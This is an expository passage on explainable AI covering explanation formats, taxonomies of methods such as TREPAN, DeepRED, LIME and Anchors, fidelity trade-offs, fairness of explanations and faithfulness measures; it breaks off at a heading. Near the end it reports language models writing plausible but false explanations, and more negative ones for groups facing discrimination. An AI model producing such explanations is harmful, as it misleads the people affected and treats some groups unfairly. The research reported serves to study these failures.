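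*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared formats on a different task, in which participants worked with Bayesian optimisation, a procedure that searches for good settings by using the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Each person saw explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language. All three formats improved performance, understanding and trust, with no significant difference between them and no sign that people relied on the explanations too much.

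The results may differ because Spillner and colleagues asked people whether to abandon an answer they had already given, which leaves more room for persuasion. But the tasks, participants and measures all differed too, so the two experiments can't show whether this is the reason. Still, they give reason to doubt any general ranking of media, such as the common claim that pictures are the most natural way to explain things.

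### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models make it easy to turn any explanation into fluent text. *Can AI Help Explain AI? (2026)* tested the effect on 128 people by adding text from a language model to visual explanations. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes, and their ratings of trust rose by 0.39. Nearly all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding, although the study can't show that one caused the other.

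Feeling that one understands is weak evidence of understanding. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings of explanations did not predict how well they performed on decision tasks. In their own results with text, the explanations that persuaded newcomers most did not help them notice errors.

A language model also passes on any faults in its input. Given the LRP scores for the applicant with A, B and D, it could reasonably write "Your answer to A played no part in our decision." She would have been refused without A, but she would have no reason to suspect a problem from reading that sentence. An expert who also had the original scores could at least ask how LRP calculated the score of 0 for A.

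The language model may not need any scores. Given only a form and a refusal, it can write a sensible reason from general knowledge of lending. Such a text is neither decompositional nor pedagogical in any useful sense, because it contains no information about the bank's model beyond the verdict.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) recommend a shift in this direction, with safeguards. Drawing on work with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts, they propose explanations that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" A nurse who reads that a patient's kidney function contributed +0.15 to a recommended dose still doesn't know whether the dose is medically sensible. A narrative that connects the recommendation to the patient's condition could help her more.

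This is a reasonable goal for helping the nurse decide. But a medical argument for a dose can be sound even if the model recommended the dose for a bad reason, so the narrative can't also serve as evidence of how the model works. Meske and colleagues say that narratives should complement technical explanations, and they acknowledge that narratives are hard to keep faithful. Readers would need to be told whether a narrative is meant to support a decision or to show how the model works.

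Readers may also prefer something they can check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system with an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or only a number for the uncertainty. All of them could open the documents the system had used, and they overwhelmingly found these the most useful source, whether the advice was right or wrong. Those who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the documents more, while those who relied on it more tended to use its explanations.

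A loan network has no such documents. The closest equivalent would be a form that let the applicant change an answer and see the new decision. She could use it to test any explanation of her refusal, whatever its medium.

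## Which theoretical criteria have been proposed for sorting explanations, and why do the taxonomies disagree?

Some schemes start from a view of what an explanation is, which sorting by medium doesn't require. They sort explanations by the standards they should meet, the thing they explain, or the kind of reason they give. Two familiar methods, the pedagogical TREPAN and the decompositional DeepRED, make these schemes easier to compare.

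### Standards from expert systems

In 1993, William Swartout and Johanna Moore proposed five standards for explanations from expert systems, which are programs that reason with rules written by people. An explanation should be faithful to what the program does and understandable to people, and the program should contain enough knowledge to answer their questions. Explanations should also take little extra work to build and shouldn't slow the program down much.

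Swartout and Moore called an explanation faithful if it used the same knowledge that the program reasons with, which is stricter than matching the program's outputs. DeepRED comes closer to this standard than TREPAN, even when TREPAN's tree reproduces every decision. TREPAN is easier to apply because it can explain any network that answers queries. These standards grade explanations instead of dividing them into kinds, so the 1995 split between decompositional and pedagogical methods affects some of the grades but doesn't define a category.

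### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mainly distinguishes transparent models from post hoc explanations. A model can be transparent because a person can work through the whole calculation, because each part has a meaning that people can grasp, or because the training procedure is well understood. The loan network meets the first condition and arguably the second, since h1 stands for "at least two of A, B and C".

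Lipton calls the second kind of transparency "decomposability". This is a property of a model, while "decompositional" describes where an explanation gets its information. DeepRED, a decompositional method, is useful precisely when a network's parts have no obvious meaning. Both DeepRED and TREPAN explain networks that have already been trained, so both are post hoc methods under Lipton's division, which doesn't make the 1995 distinction between them.

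In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) objects to the word "transparent" because someone can see all the weights of a deep network and still understand almost nothing about it. Speith prefers "ante-hoc" for models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

### The thing to explain and the information that explains it

Räz's notation puts an explanation's source of information on the left of an arrow and the thing it explains on the right. Either side can include the function F, the model M, the training procedure O, the data D, or S, the part of the world that the data describe.

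TREPAN has the type {D′, F} → F, because it explains the function by submitting new inputs D′ and recording the outputs. DeepRED has the type {D, M} → F. The notation preserves the 1995 split between decompositional and pedagogical methods, since only decompositional methods have M on the left.

The notation also covers explanations that the 1995 scheme had no category for. An explanation of type {M, O} → F might use the phases of a network's training to explain why it works well on new cases. Explanations with S on the right help people learn about the world from a model, as when a biologist studies DNA by reading a tree extracted from a promoter network. But the type doesn't fully determine the explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP have the same type, yet they can give the same applicant different scores.

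Räz further distinguishes explanations by the alternative the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks "Why did the model refuse me instead of approving me?" takes the bank's model for granted, and a counterfactual explanation can answer the question. Someone who asks "Why does the bank use this model instead of a simpler one?" is challenging the model itself, and describing a change to the application could not answer that. Räz rejects the common claim that every explanation needs a contrast, partly because choosing one too early can exclude the part of the process that most needs explaining.

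Páez sorts explanations only by whether they explain a single prediction or the whole model. TREPAN and DeepRED both explain the whole model, so this taxonomy also groups them together, whereas the 1995 split separates them. Under single predictions, Páez lists LIME, which needs only a model's outputs, alongside Grad-CAM and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which need a network's internals. Speith classifies TCAV as global, which seems more accurate because its score covers a whole class of images.

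### Borrowing a theory from science

Most philosophical theories of scientific explanation deal with single facts. Carl Hempel, for example, held that we explain a fact by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that this works for neural networks too. In the loan network, the weights and thresholds would serve as the laws and the application form as the circumstances, and the decision would follow by arithmetic.

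Páez replies that a list of weights isn't a law, because it describes one particular artefact and Hempel said that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts doesn't qualify. Pedagogical surrogates fail because Hempel's theory requires every premise to be true, and surrogates only approximate the model. Here Páez relies on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model. Rudin's claim is too strong, because the rule "D and at least two of A, B and C" matches all the loan network's decisions but also describes the one-unit network, and it can't be identical to both. For large models, though, surrogates are rarely exact.

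Fitting a method into Hempel's theory would prove little. Räz points out that philosophers have no agreed theory of scientific explanation, and that some deductions that meet Hempel's conditions are poor explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a causal theory instead. They require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and to trace the causal steps from input to output. The explanation must also refer to things that exist in the model and concern the model itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.

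They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. TREPAN's tree can have only behavioural faithfulness, because its branches don't correspond to layers. DeepRED's rules for each layer can be compared with the activations, but its final rules use only the inputs. Explanatory faithfulness therefore excludes pedagogical methods and admits only some decompositional ones.

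Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require more than a probe can show. In their view, activations represent something only if the model uses the information in them and changing them can make the model mistake one kind of input for another.

Páez denies that a network's calculation involves causes at all, because its units exchange numbers and not physical quantities. This is a serious objection to theories that define causation by physical processes, but a weaker one to theories that define it by what would happen if something changed. Páez accepts that the latter suit machine learning better. The experiment that replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones gave causal evidence in this second sense.

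### Explanation as teaching

A correct account of a mechanism can still leave the listener none the wiser. In 2021, Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *Abstraction, validation, and generalization for explainable artificial intelligence*, proposed a framework called Bayesian Teaching, in which a teacher chooses explanations to change a learner's beliefs. The probability of choosing explanation *x* to teach conclusion Θ is

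$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Here $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ is how strongly the learner would believe Θ after seeing *x*, and $P(x)$ can favour simpler explanations.

Suppose a learner thinks the loan network's rule is either "D and at least two of A, B and C" or "at least three of A, B, C and D", and considers them equally likely. The teacher can show one of two past applicants:

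- An approved applicant with A, B and D fits both rules, so the learner's belief in the correct one stays at 0.5.
- A refused applicant with A, B and C fits only the first rule, so the learner's belief in it rises to 1.

If the teacher has no other preference, it shows the refused applicant with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues analyse would always choose the better example. They warn that this can backfire if the method's assumptions about the learner are wrong.

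Their framework describes every method by its target conclusion, explanation, model of the learner and model of the teacher. RISE is a pedagogical method that covers random parts of an image and records the network's output probabilities. Its target is the image's label, its explanation is a mask that leaves the important pixels visible, and its "learner" is the network itself, given the masked image. A decompositional method in the same paper is meant to teach people a statistical model's internal representation of the average member of each class. It shows them three training images per class, and its "learner" is a model of the same kind trained only on those images.

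The framework partly preserves the 1995 split, since a target inside the model requires a learner with the same kind of internals, while a target in the model's outputs works with any form of explanation. But it does not record whether the teacher read the weights. The same rule would teach the learner equally well whether TREPAN or DeepRED produced it.

The framework does reveal each method's assumptions about its audience. RISE, in effect, assumes that a person interprets a half-covered picture the way the network does. Yang and colleagues want researchers to test such assumptions on users, including by showing them explanations expected to mislead them.

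### Explainers as mathematical processes

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes by their inputs and outputs and by how they fit together. They treat a model as a process that takes inputs X and parameters P, such as weights, and returns outputs Y. They then classify explainers by what they receive:

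$$\text{model-agnostic: } Y \times X \qquad\qquad \text{model-specific: } Y \times X \times P$$

TREPAN belongs to the first class and DeepRED to the second, so this taxonomy keeps the 1995 split, drawing it by whether the explainer receives P. However, the five-query trick counts as model-agnostic here, even though it works only on additive credit models. Barbiero and colleagues define post hoc explainers as receiving P, yet they list surrogate methods such as LIME as both post hoc and model-agnostic. LIME fits both definitions only if an explainer is allowed to ignore some of what it receives.

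A second criterion is whether an explanation is syntactic or semantic. A syntactic explanation is a sentence in a formal language, such as "pixels 3, 4 and 9 are salient". A semantic explanation gives that sentence a concrete meaning, for example by colouring the pixels. Given the same number of pixels or features, Grad-CAM and LIME can express the same sentences, even though the 1995 split puts them in different categories.

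Barbiero and colleagues criticise earlier taxonomies for relying on subjective preferences, but they take most of their categories from those taxonomies and define them mathematically. The mathematics can show that a category is well defined, but not that anyone needs it.

### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss taxonomies of explanation methods and found four ways of building the taxonomies. The last column shows where the 1995 split falls.

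| Approach | Typical categories | The 1995 split |
|---|---|---|
| By functioning, or how a method extracts information | changing inputs slightly, exploiting the model's structure, combining other explanations | roughly between the first two categories |
| By result | feature importance, surrogate models, examples | runs through every category |
| By conceptual dimensions | before or after training, model-agnostic or model-specific, local or global | close to the second dimension |
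| Mixed | training stage and model-specificity first, then simplification, feature relevance, visual and local explanations | near the top, with similar categories on both sides |

Speith thinks each approach suits different readers. For instance, people who develop new methods need to know how existing ones work, while people choosing a method for an application usually care more about the result.

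Different purposes explain why taxonomies have different categories. They don't fully explain why the same method lands in so many places:

| Method | What it draws on | How different taxonomies classify it |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | outputs | surrogate model, simplification, feature importance |
| Counterfactual explanations | outputs, sometimes gradients | local explanation, example-based explanation |
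| TCAV | activations and gradients | concept model, meta-explanation |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | gradient-based, local perturbation |
| DeepLIFT | weights and activations | perturbation-based, exploiting structure |

Some of these disagreements are only about terminology. "Simplification", for example, is another name for building a surrogate model. Others arise because taxonomies treat categories that answer different questions as alternatives. For instance, a counterfactual can be both a local explanation and an explanation by example.

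Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the input with a reference input, and both use the network's internals to do it. In the last two rows, two of the taxonomies classify these methods in opposite ways only because one is based on the comparison and the other on the use of internals. Sorting by whether a method reads anything inside the model would have put both methods in the same class in both taxonomies.

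The mixed approach has a worse problem, because it treats "visual", "local", "simplification" and "feature relevance" as mutually exclusive, although LIME could belong to all four. Two of the mixed taxonomies also omit visual and local explanations from the model-specific branch, so they have no place for a heat map made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Speith recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because these papers cover so many methods, but newcomers are the least able to spot such errors.

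### Three remedies

Speith's first remedy is a combined taxonomy that starts with the conceptual dimensions and adds functioning, result and output format. A method can have several values on one dimension. LIME, for example, can be classified as both a surrogate model and a source of feature importance.

Some difficulties remain. Speith puts both counterfactual explanations and TCAV under feature relevance, then suggests subcategories because counterfactual explanations deal with the model's own inputs, while TCAV deals with concepts that a user defines. More subcategories make the taxonomy more accurate but harder to use.

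Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach had already gone much further in that direction with their explainability fact sheets, which describe a method on more than 30 dimensions. The fact sheets include levels between the usual extremes, such as "cohort" explanations, which cover a group of cases rather than one decision or the whole model. Another level, "model-class specific", would be an accurate label for the five-query trick. Speith objects that so many dimensions no longer give an overview, although Sokol and Flach were trying to document methods thoroughly, not to survey the field.

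The second remedy, a searchable database, uses that detail. A psychologist could filter methods by result, and an auditor could filter them by the access each method requires. The third is a decision tree of questions that leads to a suitable method. Vijay Arya and colleagues had built one for developers, in which each question appears only once. Speith would let questions recur on different branches, so that one method could serve several purposes. An outside auditor of the loan network could sensibly start by asking whether the bank will share the weights, because DeepRED can't be used without them.

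### Have newer taxonomies settled anything?

Recent papers still use the familiar dimensions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sorts methods by scope, model dependence, type of explanation and timing, and cites Speith's review. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds operational cost, which matters when a method must run thousands of times. However, its "model specificity" axis covers both how much internal access a method needs and how specific its explanations are to one model. The five-query trick shows that these two properties don't always go together.

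*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations of a whole machine learning project, not only of the model. It has six categories: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the quality of that output, and the channel that communicates the results. It also lists 112 questions that users might ask. Most existing methods, including TREPAN and DeepRED, fall under the model's output, so the scheme does not help in choosing between those two, but it shows how much of a project both leave unexplained.

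*Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) points out that some taxonomies classify methods, others the explanations a system gives, and others what users want explained. One taxonomy of users' needs drew on a survey in which 84 people supplied 315 needs for explanation, not all of them about AI. A need such as "Why did the bank refuse me?" can be classified as decompositional or pedagogical only after someone chooses a way to answer it.

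Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, cover only methods that divide one prediction among its inputs. This narrow scope lets them list which mathematical properties each method has. The list is more useful for choosing between two such methods than a broad label like "feature importance", but it can't be extended to decision trees or attribution graphs.

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) makes the most useful change, which is to label the steps of a method instead of the whole method. A step can interpret the data, read something the model uses, record outputs, perform extra analysis, or select and present the findings. LIME records outputs and fits a surrogate, without reading anything inside the model. Tree SHAP reads the trees and calculates scores from them. A method that finds counterfactuals for a random forest reads the trees' leaves, searches the regions they define, and checks each candidate by running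 the model.

Labeling each step separately handles the methods that the 1995 scheme called eclectic. DEDEC, for example, gets one label for reading the weights and another for learning its rules, and nobody has to decide which matters most. The 1995 distinction can still be drawn by checking whether any step reads the model's internals.

Zhong has not yet offered evidence that different people would label the steps the same way, and says that frequent disagreement would count against the framework. The labels also don't show whether an explanation is correct. Tree SHAP gets the same labels whether it reads the trees only to save time or returns scores that depend on the trees' structure.

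### One taxonomy or several?

Räz argues for pluralism, because people ask different questions about different parts of machine learning. Not every answer is acceptable, though. If an applicant asks which small changes would reverse a refusal, the answer depends on facts about the model, not on what the applicant would like to hear. Räz hopes for a limited list of reasonable questions, with acceptable kinds of answer for each, but nobody has produced one.

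Páez doubts that a formal definition of explanation is possible and suggests that the common feature of all the methods should be that they help people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar view in their work on mechanistic interpretability. The best explanation depends partly on the user's aims, since someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

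These are good reasons to expect several taxonomies, but they don't justify all the disagreement that Speith found. A taxonomy for psychologists can leave out whether a method needs access to the model's weights, and one for auditors can leave out whether the result is a picture. But if both include the access criterion, they should agree that LIME doesn't need the weights, because that is a fact about LIME regardless of the audience.

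## Does a narrower explanation agree better with the model?

Many taxonomies include specificity, which is how narrow a part of a model's behaviour an explanation covers. That part can be one decision, a group of similar cases or the whole model. Narrower explanations often have higher fidelity because they have less to get right, but not always. In the loan network, the surrogate "refuse everyone" covers every applicant and has 75 percent fidelity. The rule "A and D, so approve" covers only four applicants and matches the network on three, which is also 75 percent. "Approve if D and at least two of A, B and C" covers everyone and always matches the network.

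Authors use "specificity" and "fidelity" in several senses. In Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, "specificity" is the chance of accepting a hypothesis when it is true. Elsewhere it means how closely a method is tied to one kind of model. "Fidelity" usually means agreement in output, so higher values are better, but *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as a surrogate's average error, so lower values are better. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) defines faithfulness as accuracy about a model's internal state and treats "high-fidelity" as another name for it.

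Fidelity also has its own scope. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a surrogate can match a model on every possible input, on a finite list of tested cases, or on something in between, such as one region of interest.

### Explaining the model or explaining a decision

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale avoid the word "global" because they expect it to confuse people from other disciplines. They call an explanation model-centric if it gives everyone the same information about a model. Such an explanation might describe the developers' intentions, the training data, the test results, or roughly how inputs lead to outputs.

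A subject-centric explanation starts from one input, which can be real or invented. Edwards and Veale distinguish four kinds. An applicant with yes for only A and D, whom the loan network refuses, might receive any of these:

- **Sensitivity-based**, about what would have changed the decision: "With a yes for B or C, you would have got the loan."
- **Case-based**, about the most similar training records: "The two past customers most like you both missed payments."
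- **Demographic-based**, about people who received the same treatment: "Two thirds of the people we refuse have no D."
- **Performance-based**, about how reliable the model is for similar people: "We are wrong about one in five customers with answers like yours."

Binns and colleagues tested the first three kinds in their study of refusals, along with explanations based on input influence.

Whether an explanation is model-centric or subject-centric doesn't determine where its information comes from:

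| | Decompositional | Pedagogical |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | DeepRED | TREPAN |
| Subject-centric | Layer-wise relevance propagation | LIME |

Some of Edwards and Veale's explanations don't belong anywhere in this table. For example, the developers' intentions and a past customer's missed payments are neither inside the model nor among its outputs.

Edwards and Veale consider subject-centric explanations more promising for the people a decision affects. They cite a 1987 experiment in which people completed a task better with such explanations than with general ones containing the same amount of information. But a subject-centric explanation can raise questions that it can't answer. In one of their examples, an applicant could reverse a refusal by either raising or lowering the same number, and would reasonably wonder why a value in between led to refusal.

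### Anchors: rules that say when they apply

LIME's weights describe the model near one input, but they don't tell the reader how near. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, addressed this problem with if-then rules. An anchor lists a few facts about an input that are meant to guarantee the model's output, whatever the other facts are. Two numbers describe a rule *R* for an input *x*:

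$$\text{precision}(R) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } R\big) \qquad \text{coverage}(R) = P\big(z \text{ satisfies } R\big)$$

Here *f* is the model and *z* is a randomly chosen input. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies, and precision is how often the rule is right about those inputs. The method looks for the rule with the most coverage among those whose precision reaches a chosen level (95 percent in the paper).

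For the applicant with yes for A, B and D, the search starts with a rule that has no conditions and tries adding each of her answers. If all sixteen applicants are equally likely, adding D raises precision from 25 to 50 percent, adding A or B raises it to 37.5 percent, and adding her "no" for C lowers it to 12.5 percent. The search therefore keeps D and repeats the process.

| Rule | Inputs covered | Right | Coverage | Precision |
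|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 16 | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| D, so approve | 8 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| A and D, so approve | 4 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| A, B and D, so approve | 2 | 2 | 12.5% | 100% |

Only the last rule is an anchor. It correctly tells her that C made no difference.

For larger models, the method has to estimate precision from a sample of queries. With the paper's settings, the target is 95 percent confidence that the rule is right at least 95 percent of the time, which is weaker than a guarantee. Coverage can also be hard to measure. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that for text, the default program looks for the shortest anchor instead, because shorter rules tend to cover more. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of test cases where a local explanation fits acceptably.

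Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on models that predicted income, reoffending and loan defaults. The anchors matched the model's predictions in 93 to 99.7 percent of the new cases they applied to, but on average each applied to only 1 to 29 percent of cases. Simulated users who applied LIME's explanations to every new case matched the model's predictions 66 to 81 percent of the time.

Much of that difference came from knowing when not to predict. When the simulated users applied LIME only above a confidence threshold tuned to match the anchors' precision, it covered more cases than anchors on the income task and fewer on the loan task. Real users couldn't have set that threshold, because tuning it required the test answers.

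The researchers also asked 26 students to predict the models' outputs, and let them answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for the income model, students made predictions for 43 percent of cases and got all of them right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89 percent and got 68 percent of those right. The LIME group made more correct predictions, but also made wrong ones in more than a quarter of all cases. For the reoffending model, about 98 percent of predictions were right after one explanation of either kind. After two explanations, 96 percent were right with anchors and 73 percent with LIME.

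Several narrow explanations can together cover many cases. For one of the models that predicted reoffending, a typical anchor covered about 5 percent of cases, but ten well-chosen anchors covered about half.

Anchors can also contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments and found conflicting anchors for every dataset and model. For example, suppose that 80 percent of the bank's applicants have B and 80 percent have C, independently of their other answers. "A and D, so approve" is then wrong only for people who lack both B and C, so its precision is 96 percent and it qualifies as an anchor. "No B and no C, so refuse" is always right. Both rules apply to an applicant with only A and D, and the network refuses her.

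### Does a simpler explanation have to be less accurate?

Edwards and Veale assume that simplifying a model reduces its performance, because otherwise nobody would need the complicated model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* also treats this as a trade-off and, like LIME, adds a complexity penalty to a measure of fit.

The trade-off holds for the best possible explanations of one type. A list of rules with up to ten conditions can express anything that a list with up to five can, so the best list with up to ten fits the same inputs at least as well as the best list with up to five. But this argument doesn't apply to explanations of different types. For the loan network, one M-of-N rule can replace three "and" rules.

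We can also infer little from it about the explanations that programs actually find. On several of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tasks, DeepRED produced more rules than a program that used only the network's inputs and outputs, but DeepRED's rules matched the network less often.

Sometimes a shorter explanation is better. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared ways of explaining models built from decision trees. One program, PyXAI, produced "direct" explanations and "sufficient" ones with fewer conditions. Both kinds were almost always right about the cases they covered, and the shorter ones tended to cover more. Similarly, in the loan network, "A, B, D and no C, so approve" is always right but covers only one applicant. Dropping the condition on C doubles the coverage without losing any precision.

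At the other extreme, an explanation can agree perfectly with the model because it simplifies nothing. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) measures the gap between a model and its surrogate by comparing their gradients. The model's plain gradients have a gap of zero by definition, but for images they often produce maps too noisy to read.

Even a small loss of fidelity can matter. *Faithful to What?* reports that surrogates with high fidelity could still miss a network's improvements over simpler models. If a bank chose a network because it handled a few difficult applications better, a surrogate could match nearly all the network's decisions and still differ from it on those applications.

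### Do simplified explanations fail unusual people?

Edwards and Veale worried in 2017 that simplified explanations may fail the people who are most likely to ask for them. These people often feel that the model has misjudged them, and they may be more likely than average to have unusual records. A simplified explanation keeps the main patterns and drops the exceptions. For example, the anchor "A and D, so approve" is correct for 96 percent of the people it covers, but the applicant with only A and D is among the other 4 percent. Edwards and Veale noted that no empirical research had tested whether simplified explanations fail these people.

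Later studies have tested part of the idea by comparing demographic groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the average:

$$\Delta = \max_j \left(\text{fidelity for everyone} - \text{fidelity for group } j\right)$$

"Refuse everyone" has 75 percent fidelity overall but only 50 percent for applicants with D, so Δ is 25 percentage points.

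Balagopalan and colleagues trained neural networks and logistic regression models on four datasets. The largest shortfalls were 21.4 points for LIME and 13.5 points for a global surrogate. Both occurred when the researchers compared racial groups using neural networks that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Most other shortfalls were two points or less.

Using fewer features in local explanations widened the gaps between groups. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the model's output, but gaps appeared when it used only some of them. The group whose explanations agreed least with the model wasn't always the minority, so a group's small size can't be the whole cause.

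Uneven fidelity can also hide discrimination. The loan network approves half of the applicants with D and none of the others, while the surrogate "refuse everyone" treats both groups the same. An auditor who saw only the surrogate would miss this difference of 50 percentage points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate's error in the difference between two groups' approval rates always equals the difference between its average errors for the two groups. The errors can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out within a group.

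Training the explanations to work more evenly across groups helped only in some cases. Reweighting the examples reduced LIME's gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but balancing the groups made little difference to most surrogate trees.

Other studies have found similar disparities and looked for causes. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared six methods in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the most likely to show them. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* and found that the disparities grew when inputs were distributed differently across groups, when the link between inputs and outcomes differed between groups, or when relevant inputs were missing. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for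 linear models.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six explanation methods on five language models, using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". They found that the quality of the explanations could differ significantly by gender, even when the models were trained only on an unbiased dataset. Because each pair contained one sentence for each gender, this is further evidence that explanation quality can differ between groups even when neither is rarer in the data.

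The study closest to Edwards and Veale's concern is *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), which took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets and had five language models turn the SHAP scores into written explanations. Certain facts about a person led the language models to make plausible but false statements, and those facts were more common in some groups than in others. Using a more faithful language model removed this disparity.

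When the language models were told a person's sex, race or other protected attribute, their texts explained less or sounded more negative for groups that face discrimination or negative stereotypes. Withholding the attribute mostly fixed the problem. Checking the SHAP scores alone would not have revealed it or the earlier problem, because both arose when the language models turned the scores into text.

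Anchors also work poorly for unusual people, but in a different way. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model gave a 57 percent chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction, so his anchor had to include nine of the twelve facts in his record. Such an anchor applies to hardly anyone else and reveals little about the model, but readers can at least tell from its length that the case is unusual, which they can't tell from a surrogate.

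It is therefore well established that explanations can be less accurate for some groups. It is still unclear whether they are less accurate for people with unusual records or for people who ask for an explanation. A bank could find out by measuring fidelity separately for customers who request one.

### Three measures that disagree

So far, fidelity has mostly meant the share of matching outputs. That measure doesn't work for an explanation that only scores the inputs or names the important ones, because such an explanation makes no prediction. Researchers test these explanations by changing the input and recording how the model's score *s* responds. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures:

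$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\right]$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity tests whether the explanation's scores φ predict how much *s* falls when a change *I* is subtracted from the input *x*. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a set *R* of important inputs. Sufficiency uses $x^{R}$, which keeps only those inputs, and comprehensiveness uses $x^{\setminus R}$, which removes them. Low values are good for infidelity and sufficiency, while high values are good for comprehensiveness.

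Suppose an explanation for the applicant with four yeses includes only D, and an approval scores 1. She would be refused without D, so D is necessary for her approval and comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible value. She would also be refused with only D, so D is not enough for approval and sufficiency is 1, the worst possible value.

Measures can also rank two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model whose score is 20 when all four inputs are present. Removing input 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. If only two inputs remain, the score is 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 7 for inputs 2 and 3, 6 for inputs 3 and 4, and 5 for inputs 1 and 4. The table compares three explanations, and *R* contains the two inputs with the highest scores in each explanation. Infidelity is calculated by removing one input at a time.

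| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | *R* | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Which explanation is better depends on the measure. For example, keeping only inputs 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, so sufficiency is 13. Keeping only inputs 3 and 4 leaves 6, which is slightly worse. But removing 3 and 4 leaves a score of 1, while removing 2 and 3 leaves 5, so 3 and 4 are the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

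None of these results is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone decides what it claims. A list of important inputs could mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. The choice between these claims should depend on what the explanation is for.

### A credit notice that leaves out the most useful reasons

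US lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values that divides the difference in score between a refused applicant and an approved reference applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this could mislead. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 into 2 for the short history and 2 for the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

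But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the problems listed in the notice. If the record of heavy use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each problem by the effect of correcting it alone isn't a complete solution. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule, but they argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualifies, because a notice should tell people where they fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows this comparison, but the researchers' illustration used a much stronger reference applicant.

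### Matching the output and matching the mechanism

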